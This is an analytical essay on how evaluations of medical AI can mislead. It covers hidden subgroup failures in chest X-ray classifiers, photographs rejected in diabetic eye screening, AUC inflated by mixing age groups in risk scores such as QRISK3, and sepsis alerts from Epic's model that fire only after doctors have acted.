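Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three methods. The first is to decide in advance which kinds of case matter and label them in the test set. They did this for a network that finds hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about 7 of the missed fractures were among the 81 through the neck of the thigh bone. This method gives a proper score for every group on the list, but it can't reveal a group that nobody thought of. It also takes a lot of expert time, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

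The second method is an error audit, in which an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. The team found the drain problem this way. An audit saves work because the expert labels only the groups that look suspicious, but it depends on the expert spotting the pattern. A rare and dangerous kind of case may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

The third is clustering, which sorts images into groups without using subgroup labels. Before classifying an image, a network reduces it to a list of numbers called features. The team applied a standard clustering method to the features of all the pneumothorax images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that a radiologist looking at both would probably have spotted. The same method failed to separate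 the known groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

One likely reason for such failures is that training makes a network discard details that don't help with its task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. If the features no longer record how a technician took an image, clustering them can't reveal that the network does worse on images taken in a certain way.

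### When the better model is worse for most images

Hidden groups can also mislead people choosing between models. Researchers usually rank models by their accuracy on test images from the same source as the training data, because models that do better there tend to do better elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* whether this holds for all images from other sources or only on average.

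The researchers trained 1,800 networks of many designs to separate X-rays that show some abnormality from X-rays that show none. The training images came from four public collections, and the 71,433 new images came from a fifth, supplied by a Boston hospital. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a grid that records which networks classified which new images correctly. The researchers fix how many images to select, and an optimiser searches for the selection on which the networks' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. They then measure the correlation again on networks that were not used in the search.

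Over all the new images the correlation was 0.86, so networks that did better on familiar data generally did better in Boston too. On a selection of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so networks that scored higher on familiar data usually did worse on those images. The team repeated the search on six other test sets, training up to 4,200 networks for each, and found such selections in all of them, covering from 6% to about half of the data.

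An invented example with two networks shows how both correlations can be true.

| Accuracy | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 85% | 80% |
| 77% of the new images | 70% | 72% |
| The other 23% | 90% | 70% |
| All new images | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Network A scores better on both averages because it is far better on 23% of the images, although it is slightly worse on the other 77%. Choosing A would be reasonable for a hospital whose patients resemble the whole Boston set. It would be a mistake for a hospital that sees few patients like those in the 23%, or one where errors on the other 77% do more harm.

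The affected patients are hard to identify. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the selected images differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in how many showed medical devices, and in some findings around the lungs and heart. But the reported differences are too small for a doctor to recognise an affected patient by them. For example, a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the new ones. Tests on fresh networks show that the reversal is not an accident of particular networks, but only fresh images could show whether it would recur in next year's patients.

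### Fifteen groups found by clustering

A model's failures don't always match the groups that developers have labelled, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026). Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues compared labelled groups with groups found by clustering in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart using CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford with unusually full patient records.

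To find the groups, they described each image by its features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and by the heart network's output. They clustered one set of images into 15 groups and assigned 22,281 separate test images to them. They compared the network's results in each group with its results on everyone else, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the many comparisons. They also checked which patient records were unusually common in each group.

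| | Groups defined by patient records | Groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

The wider ranges are partly a result of the method. The clustering uses the heart network's own output, so it tends to put images the network flags in one group and images it clears in others. If the network flags every image in a group, its sensitivity there is 100% and its specificity is 0%, however good the network is. The worst group comes close, with 98% and 2%. The network's 61% accuracy on that group is therefore roughly its positive predictive value on those images, which evaluators could have calculated without clustering.

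This objection applies less to AUC, which differed significantly in only one of the 15 groups, the same one. Even in that group, some of the drop is expected, because images that all have high outputs are harder to rank against each other.

Repeating the clustering with features from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, helps check the other groups. A group made up mainly of flagged images appeared both times, with 61% accuracy each time. A group with many pacemakers also appeared both times, with 76% accuracy the first time and 73% the second. A group of men with a high body mass index, among whom the network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts, appeared only the first time, and a group of older patients appeared only the second time. Several groups matched nothing in the records.

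Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on images to which they had added two artificial marks, and it recovered all four combinations. This test was easy because they had designed the marks to have a strong effect. They also retrained the network to do better on the pacemaker group, and balanced accuracy on 200 images with pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, that gain could be due to chance.

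They suggest sending patients from weak groups to a specialist instead of relying on the network. This makes sense for the pacemaker group, which appeared in both runs. If a group disappears when the features change, it would be wise to confirm the weakness on new patients first.

### Another hospital, another age group

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. The table gives the AUC, averaged over six labels, for the design that did best on three of the four collections when trained and tested on the same collection.

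| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert (Stanford) | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Many networks did little better than guessing on another hospital's images, a far larger drop than the heart-valve models showed at a new hospital. One explanation is that a network can learn to rely on differences between image collections that have nothing to do with disease, such as scanner settings or text markers. Such differences must exist, because a network that Rafferty and Rajan trained to guess which collection an image came from was right about 98% of the time.

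The same design also did unequally well on patients of different ages and sexes within each collection.

| Share of images, and AUC | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34%, 0.80 | 45%, 0.90 | 53%, 0.91 |
| Men | 66%, 0.85 | 55%, 0.93 | 47%, 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 19%, 0.60 | 32%, 0.85 | 6%, 0.68 |
| 40 to 64 | 49%, 0.88 | 56%, 0.94 | 31%, 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 32%, 0.75 | 12%, 0.61 | 63%, 0.82 |

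Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the network does worse on groups with few training images. That fits many of the figures but not those for PadChest, where women and people over 65 were each in the majority and still had lower scores. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* also reports modestly better results for men on a pneumonia test set with equal numbers of each sex. Something other than the number of training images must also contribute, possibly the quality of the labels.

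### Wrong labels or harder patients?

In most cases a program extracted the labels for these hundreds of thousands of images from the radiologists' written reports, without anyone rereading the images. The program can mistake "no evidence of pneumonia" for pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For pneumothorax, agreement was between 20% and 40%.

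When the radiologists rejected a label, the original report usually supported them (in 61 of 71 cases for MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 for CheXpert), so most of these errors came from the labeling program. But the two radiologists also disagreed with each other on a fifth of the images, often because one of them saw nothing wrong, so some images aren't enough to settle which label is right.

Wrong labels lower a model's score even when the model is right. If the "healthy" labels are correct and the errors among the "sick" labels are unrelated to the model's output, then

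measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × share of "sick" labels that are correct.

Wrong labels could explain much of the gap in the drain example. Suppose the network's true AUC is 0.94 with or without a drain. A measured AUC of 0.77 on the untreated patients would then require 39% of their pneumothorax labels to be wrong, since 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.61 = 0.77. That is less than the error rate the radiologists found for pneumothorax in the other two collections, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains. Wrong labels probably don't explain all of the gap, though, because the radiologist who audited the errors found many untreated pneumothoraces among the cases the network had missed.

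An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by having at least two radiologists read random samples from the weak group and a strong group, without seeing the labels or the model's output. The evaluator then scores the model against the new readings. If the gap closes, the labels caused it. If the gap remains and the radiologists agreed easily, the model is missing something a person can see. If the radiologists disagreed with each other, the cases are probably hard for both radiologists and the model.

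We can sometimes tell from existing data whether wrong labels caused a drop in score. They can't explain most of the drop between Stanford and Boston, because the same program labelled both collections and the networks scored 0.85 and 0.88 on their own collections.

The OODSelect result is harder to judge because mislabelled images could also produce a negative correlation. A better network is more likely to contradict a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues checked this by selecting the images that the networks most often got wrong, where label errors should be concentrated, and found a correlation close to zero. This makes label error a less likely cause, but rereading a few hundred of the 55,000 images would be stronger evidence.

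### A hospital's own test of 410 images

A hospital can run a small version of these checks itself before buying a model. In *The Challenge Dataset* (2022), Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues ran such a check at Trillium Health Partners, a community hospital group in Ontario, Canada. The commercial product they tested marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first.

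The procedure has five steps:

1. Define how the hospital will use the model.
2. List the kinds of case that could expose a dangerous weakness.
3. Calculate how many images each kind needs.
4. Collect the images and label them.
5. Compare the results with the developer's figures, and have a radiologist review the errors.

In the third step, the hospital chooses the lowest sensitivity it would accept. If the developer reports 95%, the hospital needs 68 abnormal images for a minimum of 85%, or 19 for a minimum of 70%.

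The team used the 250 most recent X-rays to stand for ordinary patients and added 160 that they had chosen for difficulty.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's figures | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| 250 recent X-rays | 75.2% | 82.9% |
| 40 poor-quality images | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 40 critical findings | 52.5% | – |
| 20 unusual findings | 50.0% | – |
| 20 with a single finding | 50.0% | – |

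About half of the hospital's chest X-rays are abnormal, so out of every 1,000 X-rays, the product would leave about 124 abnormal ones in the slower queue. Based on the developer's figures, it would leave about 20. The radiologist's review also found an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can mean a patient needs urgent surgery. The product missed it, and so did three networks that the team had trained on public collections for comparison.

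Part of the fall may come from the hospital's broader definition of "abnormal". The product looks for ten conditions of the lungs and the space around them, while the hospital's set included problems outside that list. The broader definition is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whose X-ray to read first, but the developer's figures may be accurate for the narrower task.

The 410 images are only about 1% of the hospital's yearly total, and the team estimated that radiologists could collect over 80% of them within six months by flagging suitable cases as they came up. Sanayei and colleagues did not retrain the product or measure any effect on patients. They suggest using the results to warn radiologists about known weaknesses, or to switch a model off for wards where it is likely to fail.

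The set also included 40 pneumothorax images, 20 with a chest tube and 20 without, to test for the drain problem. The product flagged 60% of each group. The network trained on ChestX-ray14, the collection where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem, flagged 50% of the images with a tube and 60% of those without. These results can't rule the problem out, because the margin of error on 20 images is about 20 points and a model that only marks an image as abnormal may be reacting to something other than the pneumothorax. To reliably detect a difference between 80% and 60%, a hospital would need about 80 images in each group.

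## Diabetic eye screening: photographs the system cannot grade

The X-ray product that the Ontario hospital tested had to mark every image as normal or abnormal, including the 40 poor-quality ones. Programs that look for eye disease usually check image quality first and give no diagnosis if the photograph is too dark or blurred. Evaluators then have to decide how to count the patients without a result, which can change a score by more than 10 points.

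Most of these programs look for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, but early treatment often preserves sight. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most dangerous grade. They also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Most researchers call a case "referable", meaning a specialist should see the patient, if the retinopathy is at least moderate or the patient has macular oedema.

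In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, an early and much-cited paper from Google, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs and compared its output with the majority opinion of seven or eight ophthalmologists. On photographs from US screening sites, the network had an AUC of 0.991. At a decision threshold suited to screening, it had 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity.

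Those figures cover 8,788 photographs. The researchers left out another 1,158, or 12% of the set, because the ophthalmologists had judged them not fully gradable. In their other test set, a public collection from three French hospitals, only 3 of 1,748 photographs were ungradable. Among the training photographs that doctors had checked for quality, 25% were ungradable.

Gulshan and colleagues also published an analysis that kept the 1,158 photographs and treated them as cases the system should flag. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 96.7%, but specificity fell to 84.0%, so false alarms rose from about 7 to 16 in every 100 photographs without referable disease. Many of the extra false alarms were presumably photographs that the doctors could read but the system judged ungradable.

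### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google began testing its system there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. The system could in principle give an answer in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in eleven clinics and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

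The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set a strict quality limit to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures, and slow internet connections delayed the acceptable ones. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

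Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. A test that counts only graded photographs would not measure any of these problems.

### Three ways to count a rejected patient

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have referable disease. The system cannot grade the photographs of 150 people, 20 of whom have the disease. On the other 850, it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 72 of the 80 people with referable disease and clears 693 of the 770 without it.

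| The 150 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent to a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 72/80 = 90% | 693/770 = 90% | 149 |
| Counted as cleared, so the sick ones are misses | 72/100 = 72% | 823/900 = 91% | 149 |
| Counted as referrals | 92/100 = 92% | 693/900 = 77% | 299 |

The right row depends on what the clinic does with the 150 people. If it sends them home with no further check, it finds 72 of the 100 sick people with the system's help. If it sends them to a specialist who diagnoses them correctly, it finds 92. Leaving them out is correct only if staff can successfully retake every rejected photograph and the system then does as well on these patients as on the others.

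Referring all 150 rejected patients finds 20 sick people and leads to 130 unneeded visits. That is worthwhile for anyone whose threshold probability, the lowest risk at which they would act, is below 20/150, or 13%. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends a yearly eye examination for everyone with diabetes, which in this clinic amounts to acting on a risk of 10%. By that standard, referral is the right choice. At that threshold, net benefit is 69 per 1,000 if the clinic refers the rejected patients and 63 if it sends them home.

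The policy also doubles the number of people referred to specialists, and it works only if they go. If half of the patients whose photographs were rejected did not go, the clinic would find 82 of the sick people instead of 92. Thailand has few specialists, so the extra visits could also delay treatment for patients whom the system had flagged for visible disease. Better photographs would largely avoid these problems.

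### The IDx-DR trial

In most datasets nobody knows which of the rejected patients were sick, because the doctors who supply the reference diagnosis see the same poor photograph. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, avoided this by having a professional photographer take a second set of pictures of every patient, covering more of the retina, and a scan of the retina's thickness. A specialist reading centre graded them. The trial tested a system called IDx-DR, and the system's maker funded it.

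The trial recruited 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary-care practices. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed an eye, operated the system after four hours of training. If the system rejected the pictures three times, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

Of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, 819 (96.1%) got a result from the system. Of the 33 who didn't, 10 had the disease it was meant to detect, "more than mild" retinopathy or macular oedema. Nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils, so without the drops the system might have rejected about as large a share as in Thailand.

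| The 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as cleared | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| Counted as referrals | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, shows which row applies. Its warnings tell clinics to retest a patient without a result immediately or refer them to an eye-care provider, because they may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract. Under that rule, leaving out the 33 patients did not lower the published sensitivity, but it raised the specificity by about three points. The differences are small because the system rejected few people.

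Another 40 patients had no reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the system was wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

The 73 patients missing from the main analysis for either reason differed systematically from the rest. Almost half had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the others, and almost half were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A fair comparison of the system's accuracy between racial groups would therefore have to include the patients without results.

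### Correcting for enrichment

Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more cases of retinopathy to measure sensitivity. These people made up 319 of the 819 patients, and 32% of them had the target disease, compared with 19% of the rest.

People with high blood sugar who do not have the target disease are probably more likely to have mild retinopathy, which is easily mistaken for it. The researchers expected this to lower specificity, so they planned a correction in advance. They fitted a statistical model with enrichment as a factor and used it to estimate a specificity of 90.7% for patients recruited in the ordinary way, compared with 89.5% for everyone. These figures imply a specificity of about 87% among the enriched patients, a modest spectrum effect in the expected direction.

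Abràmoff and colleagues made no such correction for sensitivity, since the purpose of the enrichment was to add more severe cases. The published 87.2% differs from the 87.4% in the table only because of an adjustment for small samples. The published figure may be somewhat high for ordinary patients with diabetes. The system detected every patient whose retinopathy was above the lowest level that counted as disease, and 24 of the 25 patients it missed were at that lowest level, with no macular oedema visible in the photographs. If such borderline cases make up a larger share of disease among ordinary patients, the system will miss a larger share of disease. However, the study found that blood sugar had no significant effect on sensitivity, which suggests that the difference is not large.

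An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the broader range of patients and the less experienced photographers. They also point out that the reading centre's images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's, so part of the drop comes from a stricter reference standard.

### Higher scores from rejecting more patients

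A developer can raise both sensitivity and specificity by making a system reject more photographs. The maker of IDx-DR later tested a new version on 850 patients from the same trial, and Innolitics lists the results from the FDA filing. The percentages are precise enough to calculate the number of patients behind each one.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 819 (96.35%) | 809 (95.18%) |
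| Sensitivity | 173/198 = 87.37% | 171/195 = 87.69% |
| Specificity | 556/621 = 89.53% | 553/614 = 90.07% |

The new version found two fewer sick patients and correctly cleared three fewer healthy ones, yet its sensitivity and specificity are both higher. If clinics refer everyone without a result, it misses one fewer sick patient than the original and sends three more healthy people to a specialist. The two versions are practically equivalent. If the number of rejected patients had changed more, a buyer who compared only these scores could easily have chosen the wrong version.

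### Seven algorithms on veterans' photographs

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven algorithms on every photograph from 23,724 US veterans whom hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta had screened between 2006 and 2018, with no option to leave patients out. For each visit, an algorithm had to answer "refer" or "do not refer". The correct answer was "refer" if the patient had any retinopathy, even mild, or if the photographs were ungradable.

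The seven algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the hospitals' original grades. All seven were already in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five took part on condition that their algorithms remain anonymous. Companies that expected poor results had a reason to decline, so algorithms across the full market may perform worse.

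The sensitivities are hard to interpret because ungradable visits made up 46% of the visits that an algorithm should have referred. An algorithm that caught every case of retinopathy but referred none of the ungradable visits would have had a sensitivity of 54%. In some of the visits counted as misses, an algorithm may also have correctly classified photographs as healthy that a human grader had judged ungradable.

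The same rule affects the comparison between cities. A positive result was right 42% to 63% of the time in Seattle and 25% to 39% of the time in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues suggest that this reflects a higher prevalence of retinopathy in Seattle (30%) than in Atlanta (15%), but those figures include the ungradable visits. Without them, retinopathy appeared in 13.7% of visits in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. The share of ungradable visits differed much more, at 16.2% in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta. Atlanta's staff gave every patient eye drops, had extensive training and retook poor pictures.

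To compare the algorithms with human graders more fairly, three eye specialists regraded 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. Against this standard, the hospitals' own graders had 82.2% sensitivity and 84.4% specificity. One algorithm came close, with 80.5% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity. Two others had higher sensitivity than the graders, at 92.7%, but lower specificity.

The most worrying result comes from the photographs that could be graded. The hospitals' graders caught every case of moderate or worse retinopathy in these, while three of the algorithms did significantly worse. One missed 26% of the proliferative cases, which need treatment most urgently.

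### High scores in routine use

Later studies show that a system can keep a high score on ordinary patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a prospective study of Google's system in Thailand's national screening programme. Among 7,651 patients, the system had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for retinopathy that threatens sight. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight.

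By 2025 the same system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had ophthalmologists grade photographs from a random sample of 4,537 of these people, drawn over more than four years. On gradable photographs, the system had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to referral, so the programme referred all 146 patients with severe disease. With 146 cases, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as 2%.

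The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, whereas the ophthalmologists found 13.1% ungradable. Ophthalmologists could read at least 351 of the 947 rejected photographs. The programme refers patients who receive no grade, and in this sample rejection led to more referrals than disease did. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality limit to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own limit.

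The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Two further choices may have raised the accuracy figures. The researchers kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The figures also exclude photographs that the ophthalmologists could not grade, and nobody reported how many of those patients had severe disease.

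Other systems reject far fewer patients. In a trial of AEYE-DS, which its maker filed with the FDA, 99.1% of patients got a result, according to Innolitics. With so few patients missing a result, the way they are counted barely affects the sensitivity, which was 94.7% with two photographs per eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, including the maker's staff, has since reported three trials with more than 1,200 patients. In England, the EyeArt system had 95.7% sensitivity on 30,405 consecutive screening visits, a figure cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026).

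Quality still varies widely between products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several algorithms for India's public health system and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. The algorithm the researchers judged best overall had a specificity of 96% but missed almost a third of cases.

Accuracy also leaves out people who never have their eyes checked. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Even a perfect specialist would therefore find at most about half of the cases each year if the sick were as likely to attend as the healthy. A system at the family doctor's office that detects 87% of cases could find more, if patients see a specialist when it flags them or cannot grade their photographs. A randomised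 trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites, found that an automated system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. There is less direct evidence on eyesight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most studies of these systems measure diagnostic accuracy, and few are trials that measure what happens to patients.

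## Clinical risk scores: when a broader population raises the score

Eye-screening systems detect existing disease. Doctors also use models that estimate a person's chance of future illness from facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Testing such a model on a wider range of people often raises its performance score, but the higher score can be less useful.

### Pairs from different groups

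Researchers usually judge risk models by AUC, counting a pair as half when the sick and the healthy person have the same output. Unlike accuracy, which always falls between the lowest and highest subgroup figures, AUC can be higher than the AUC of every subgroup, because many pairs combine people from different subgroups. If g and h stand for any two subgroups, including the same one twice, then

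AUC = sum over every g and h of (share of sick people from g) × (share of healthy people from h) × (AUC for sick people from g against healthy people from h).

A risk score might use only whether a patient is old or young. In a hypothetical population, 90% of the people who fall ill are old, compared with 30% of those who stay healthy.

| Sick person | Healthy person | Share of pairs | AUC for these pairs | Contribution |
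|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Old | Young | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 1 | 0.630 |
| Young | Old | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Young | Young | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| **All pairs** | | 100% | | **0.80** |

The score gives all old people one output and all young people another, so its AUC is 0.50 within each age group. The overall AUC is 0.80 because in most pairs of a sick and a healthy person, the sick person is old and the healthy person is young. If a researcher tested the score on old people and then added young people, the AUC would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, although the score had not changed.

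In the Mayo Clinic experiment, the AUC fell because the added patients were hard to tell apart from the severe cases. Adding young people to a test of a heart-risk score raises the AUC, because nearly all of them are at very low risk and easy to rank below the people who fall ill.

### A heart-risk score for adults of all ages

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, in the next ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built it from the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 at general practices in England (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). It uses age and some twenty other facts about the patient, including blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Family doctors use the result to decide which patients to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

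*Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* (2021) reports a test of QRISK3 on 2.9 million people from a different database of UK practices. Patients joined and left at different times, so the researchers used the C-statistic, a version of AUC that compares people by who had a heart attack or stroke first. It was 0.865 for women and 0.834 for men, but below 0.65 in every age group from 65 up. In 2022 the same team, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, published a fuller breakdown for a random third of these people in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*.

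| QRISK3's C-statistic | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 25–84 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Aged 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| Aged 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| Aged 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| No other long-term illness | 0.861 | 0.824 |
| Illness score of 1 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Illness score of 2 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| Illness score of 3 or more | 0.754 | 0.695 |

The illness score is a modified Charlson index, which gives points for serious long-term conditions. The overall figure is higher than the figure for any age group, so pairs of people from different age groups must average above 0.863. The figure falls less within illness groups, probably because each still contains a wide range of ages.

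A doctor deciding which 75-year-olds should take a statin is choosing among people of the same age, so the relevant figure is about 0.6, not far above chance. Even that may overstate how well the score works for them, because the oldest group spans ten years and some of the score's success within it comes from ranking 84-year-olds above 75-year-olds. The 0.86 mostly comes from older people having more heart attacks than younger ones, which the doctor already knows. These figures are less certain than the size of the database suggests, because practices had recorded cholesterol for only 15% of these people and the researchers had to estimate the rest.

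A low C-statistic among older people would not matter much if the predicted risks were right. If every 75-year-old had a 20% risk, a doctor could sensibly offer all of them a statin without ranking them. Livingstone and colleagues point out that the 10% cut-off used in England and Wales at the time effectively recommends statins for all older people anyway. But QRISK3 also overestimates risk in this group. Its statistical method treats people who die of something else as if they had left the study and could still have had a heart attack later. This hardly matters at age 30, but about a fifth of people aged 75 to 84 died of other causes during the study.

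The team built two replacements that allow for these deaths. The better calibrated one, CRISK-CCI, also uses the illness score. Its C-statistic for men was 0.819, lower than QRISK3's 0.832, but its predicted risks were closer to what happened. At the 10% cut-off it recommended treatment for fewer people, and the team estimated that doctors would need to treat fewer people to prevent one heart attack or stroke. This estimate assumes that everyone takes the statin and that it cuts risk by a quarter. Any stricter cut-off would also produce part of this gain, because treating only people at higher risk prevents more disease per person treated. A hospital or health service that chose between QRISK3 and CRISK-CCI by C-statistic would have picked QRISK3, whose predicted risks were less accurate for older men.

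### How much other scores gain

The size of this effect depends on how much a score relies on age or any other fact that separates the groups. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts death in intensive care from vital signs, notes and patient details recorded in the first 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.89 overall and 0.86 among patients over 75. A score based largely on age gives two 80-year-olds similar results, but measurements of how ill they currently are can separate them.

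The AUC of an unchanged surgical risk score can vary widely between groups of patients. Yin and Du (2026), in *Modified frailty index versus risk analysis index for 30-day mortality*, pooled results for two scores that doctors use before operations to estimate the risk of death within a month. The Risk Analysis Index, which includes age, had an average AUC of 0.767 over 30 groups of patients. For a new group, they predict an AUC between 0.58 and 0.89. The modified Frailty Index, which relies mostly on patients' other illnesses and whether they need help with daily life, averaged 0.634, with a narrower predicted range of 0.55 to 0.71. Yin and Du conclude that these averages are not fixed properties of the scores, because the groups differed in their operations, health and years of surgery.

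### Sepsis alerts after doctors have acted

A test set can also gain easy cases when evaluators count predictions made too late to be useful. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. The company also sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets.

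Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study from the University of Michigan's hospital, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) and raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). About one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

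Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way is trained to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and excluded scores recorded after a patient met them. Singh does not think Epic's calculation was wrong, but he thinks its definition isn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

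In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then asked how much of the model's performance came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They used data from 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen.

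| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

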